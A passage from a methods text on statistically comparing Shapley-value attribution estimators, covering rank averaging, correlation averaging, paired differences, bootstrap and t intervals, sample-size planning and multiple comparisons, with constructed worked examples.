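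The 14-problem average excludes the forest-fire data because that problem has no result at 8,192 calls. ShapleyOG also has its worst rank on this problem for most budgets. Including the problem where results exist would raise the average rank by about 0.1, which would not change the conclusion.

Ranks do not measure the size of a lead, as the comparison of OddSHAP with Regression MSR showed. An average rank of 2 also does not distinguish an estimator that always comes second from one that alternates between first and third. The order of two estimators can depend on which other estimators are included. In a constructed example, A beats B on six of ten test examples, so their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. Adding C, which comes last on those six and between B and A on the other four, increases A's average rank to 1.8 and leaves B's at 1.6, so B now appears better than A even though neither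 estimator has changed.

Comparing estimators in pairs avoids this. The evaluator can report how often estimator A has a smaller error than estimator B, along with the geometric mean of the ratio of their errors. Rundel and colleagues say that ShapleyOG leads whether they compare arithmetic means of the errors, geometric means or ranks.

The comparison with ShaplEIG is less certain for individual problems. A single run of ShaplEIG could take up to 23 hours, so the comparison used only ten seeds per problem, and some of the variation between problems may be noise.

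The problems are a third source of spread. Thirty seeds on each of 14 problems do not provide 420 independent measurements of how an estimator would do on a new data set. At 256 calls, ShapleyOG's average ranks on the 14 problems have a standard deviation of about 0.6, so its overall average rank has a standard error of 0.17. More seeds would make each problem's average more precise but would hardly reduce this standard error.

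### Averaging correlations and recall

Rank correlations need some care because they cannot exceed 1. Statisticians often average correlations by way of Fisher's transformation,

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

One way to average correlations is to convert each correlation r to Fisher's z, average the z values and convert the result back. The plain average of 0.2 and 0.9 is 0.55, but this method gives 0.68. The transformation makes sense when each correlation comes from a sample and all of them estimate the same underlying value, because the sampling error of z hardly depends on r.

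Neither condition holds here. The features of an input are the whole set, and the estimator ranks features better for some inputs than for others. Fisher's transformation also gives extra weight to nearly perfect scores, and a perfect correlation makes z infinite. If nine examples have a correlation of 0.5 and one has a correlation of 1, Fisher's method gives an average of 0.64 when the last is capped at 0.99 and 0.70 when it is capped at 0.999. The plain average is 0.55, requires no cap and is easier to explain, so it is usually the better choice.

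Pooling the features of all examples into one list is a more serious mistake. Suppose two examples have reference values of (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13), and the estimates are (3, 2, 1) and (13, 12, 11). The estimates reverse the order of the features in each example, so the Spearman correlation is −1 for both. Pooling the six features gives a Spearman correlation of +0.54 and a Pearson correlation of 0.95. Both pooled correlations are positive mostly because the estimator correctly gives the second example larger attributions.

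Pooling is appropriate if the user will compare features across examples, for instance to find the 100 most influential passages in a collection of prompts. If the user will explain one prediction at a time, the evaluator should compute the correlation for each example and then average the correlations.

Averaging the attributions before scoring them also changes what the score measures. Suppose two features have reference values of (0.4, 0.1) on one example and (0.1, 0.4) on another, and an estimator swaps them both times. The estimator and the reference both average (0.25, 0.25), so the estimator would get a perfect score despite being wrong on each example. This score is only relevant to someone who wants to know which features matter across the whole data set.

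The same applies to averaging over runs. If an evaluator averages ten estimates of the same attribution before scoring them, an unbiased estimator's MSE falls to a tenth, but a user who runs the estimator once would not get that accuracy. The evaluator should score each run separately and average the scores, unless the budget includes the calls from all ten runs.

Recall at k can only take a few values. With k = 5 and ten examples, there are 50 features to find, so average recall moves in steps of 0.02. The difference between 0.72 and 0.74 is one feature on one example. Averaging over several runs per example makes the steps smaller, but the result still depends on the same ten inputs.

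### Comparing estimators on the same examples

Because inputs differ so much in difficulty, two estimators tested on different examples may get different scores for that reason alone. The evaluator can avoid this by pairing the results:

1. Decide which inputs the comparison is about, and choose examples from them at random before running any estimator.
2. Compute one reference per example and use it for every estimator.
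3. Run every estimator on every example, with the same budget and number of runs.
4. Average each estimator's scores over its runs on an example, then subtract one estimator's average from the other's.
5. Compute the mean of these differences and a confidence interval for it.

The next table shows constructed normalised errors for ten examples.

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
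|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator A | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.105 |
| Estimator B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| B minus A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.020 |

Ignoring the pairs would give a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.07 to 0.11, so either estimator could be better. The paired differences give an interval of 0.013 to 0.027, which clearly favours A. The same examples are hard for both estimators, and subtraction removes this shared difficulty.

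The evaluator can also compute the interval with the bootstrap, which resamples the examples. The evaluator draws ten examples with replacement from the original ten, keeps each example's scores together, and computes the mean difference. After repeating this 10,000 times, the evaluator takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results, here about 0.014 to 0.025. The evaluator should resample whole examples, because resampling individual runs or features would again treat related scores as independent. Prompts from the same document should also be kept together.

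When pairing removes most of the spread between examples, repeated runs become more useful because a larger share of the remaining spread comes from the runs. Suppose that two estimators each have the standard deviations of the first constructed case, 0.10 between examples and 0.05 within them, and that their expected scores have a correlation of 0.95 across examples. With ten examples and one run each, the standard error of the difference is 0.050 without pairing and 0.024 with it. Ten runs per example reduce the paired figure to 0.012. Additional runs cannot reduce it below 0.010 unless more examples are added.

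An evaluator can also use these figures to choose the number of examples in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02, the evaluator would need about 118 examples with one run each, or 30 with ten runs each. At 100,000 calls per reference and 1,000 per run, the first design takes 12 million calls and the second takes 3.6 million. A pilot with five or ten examples and two runs each can give rough values for the standard deviations.

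Choosing test examples at random matters as much as averaging their scores correctly. The first ten rows of a file may all come from the same source, and prompts chosen as illustrations are often unusually easy to explain. Evaluators sometimes compare estimators only on short inputs, where exact references are feasible to compute, and the results then apply only to short inputs. Dropping examples on which an estimator failed or ran out of time would favour that estimator, so the evaluator should score these by a rule fixed beforehand.

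### How far to trust an interval from ten examples

Statisticians who write about language-model benchmarks disagree about intervals for small samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values is approximately normal. It also recommends using paired differences and adjusting standard errors for questions that come in related groups.

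In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that the normal approximation makes intervals too narrow for small benchmarks. They prefer Bayesian intervals or formulas designed for counts of right and wrong answers.

In attribution comparisons, their warning applies most directly to the all-or-nothing score for top-k sets. If an estimator finds the whole set on all ten examples, the scores have no spread, so the normal interval runs from 1 to 1. The bootstrap gives the same interval because every resample is perfect. An exact binomial interval runs from 0.69 to 1, which is much more believable.

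Their formulas for right and wrong answers do not apply to continuous scores such as normalised error. With ten examples, the evaluator should at least use the t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation and gives an interval about 15% wider than the normal approximation. The simple bootstrap does not allow for this uncertainty, and with ten examples its interval is typically about 18% narrower than the t interval.

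Neither method can account for a rare large error that is missing from the sample. If the errors are all positive and very skewed, analysing the logarithm of the ratio between the two estimators' errors helps. In the paired example, B's error is 27% higher than A's by the geometric mean, with an interval from 13% to 42%. This figure describes a typical ratio, so someone who cares about the total error still needs the mean difference.

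Comparing several estimators also produces many intervals. Six estimators form 15 pairs, which gives 75 comparisons across five budgets. Even if all the estimators were equally accurate, about four of the 75 intervals would exclude zero on average. The evaluator can name one main comparison in advance, or use wider intervals for the rest. Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons is a simple and cautious way to widen them, but with 75 comparisons and ten examples it more than doubles their width.
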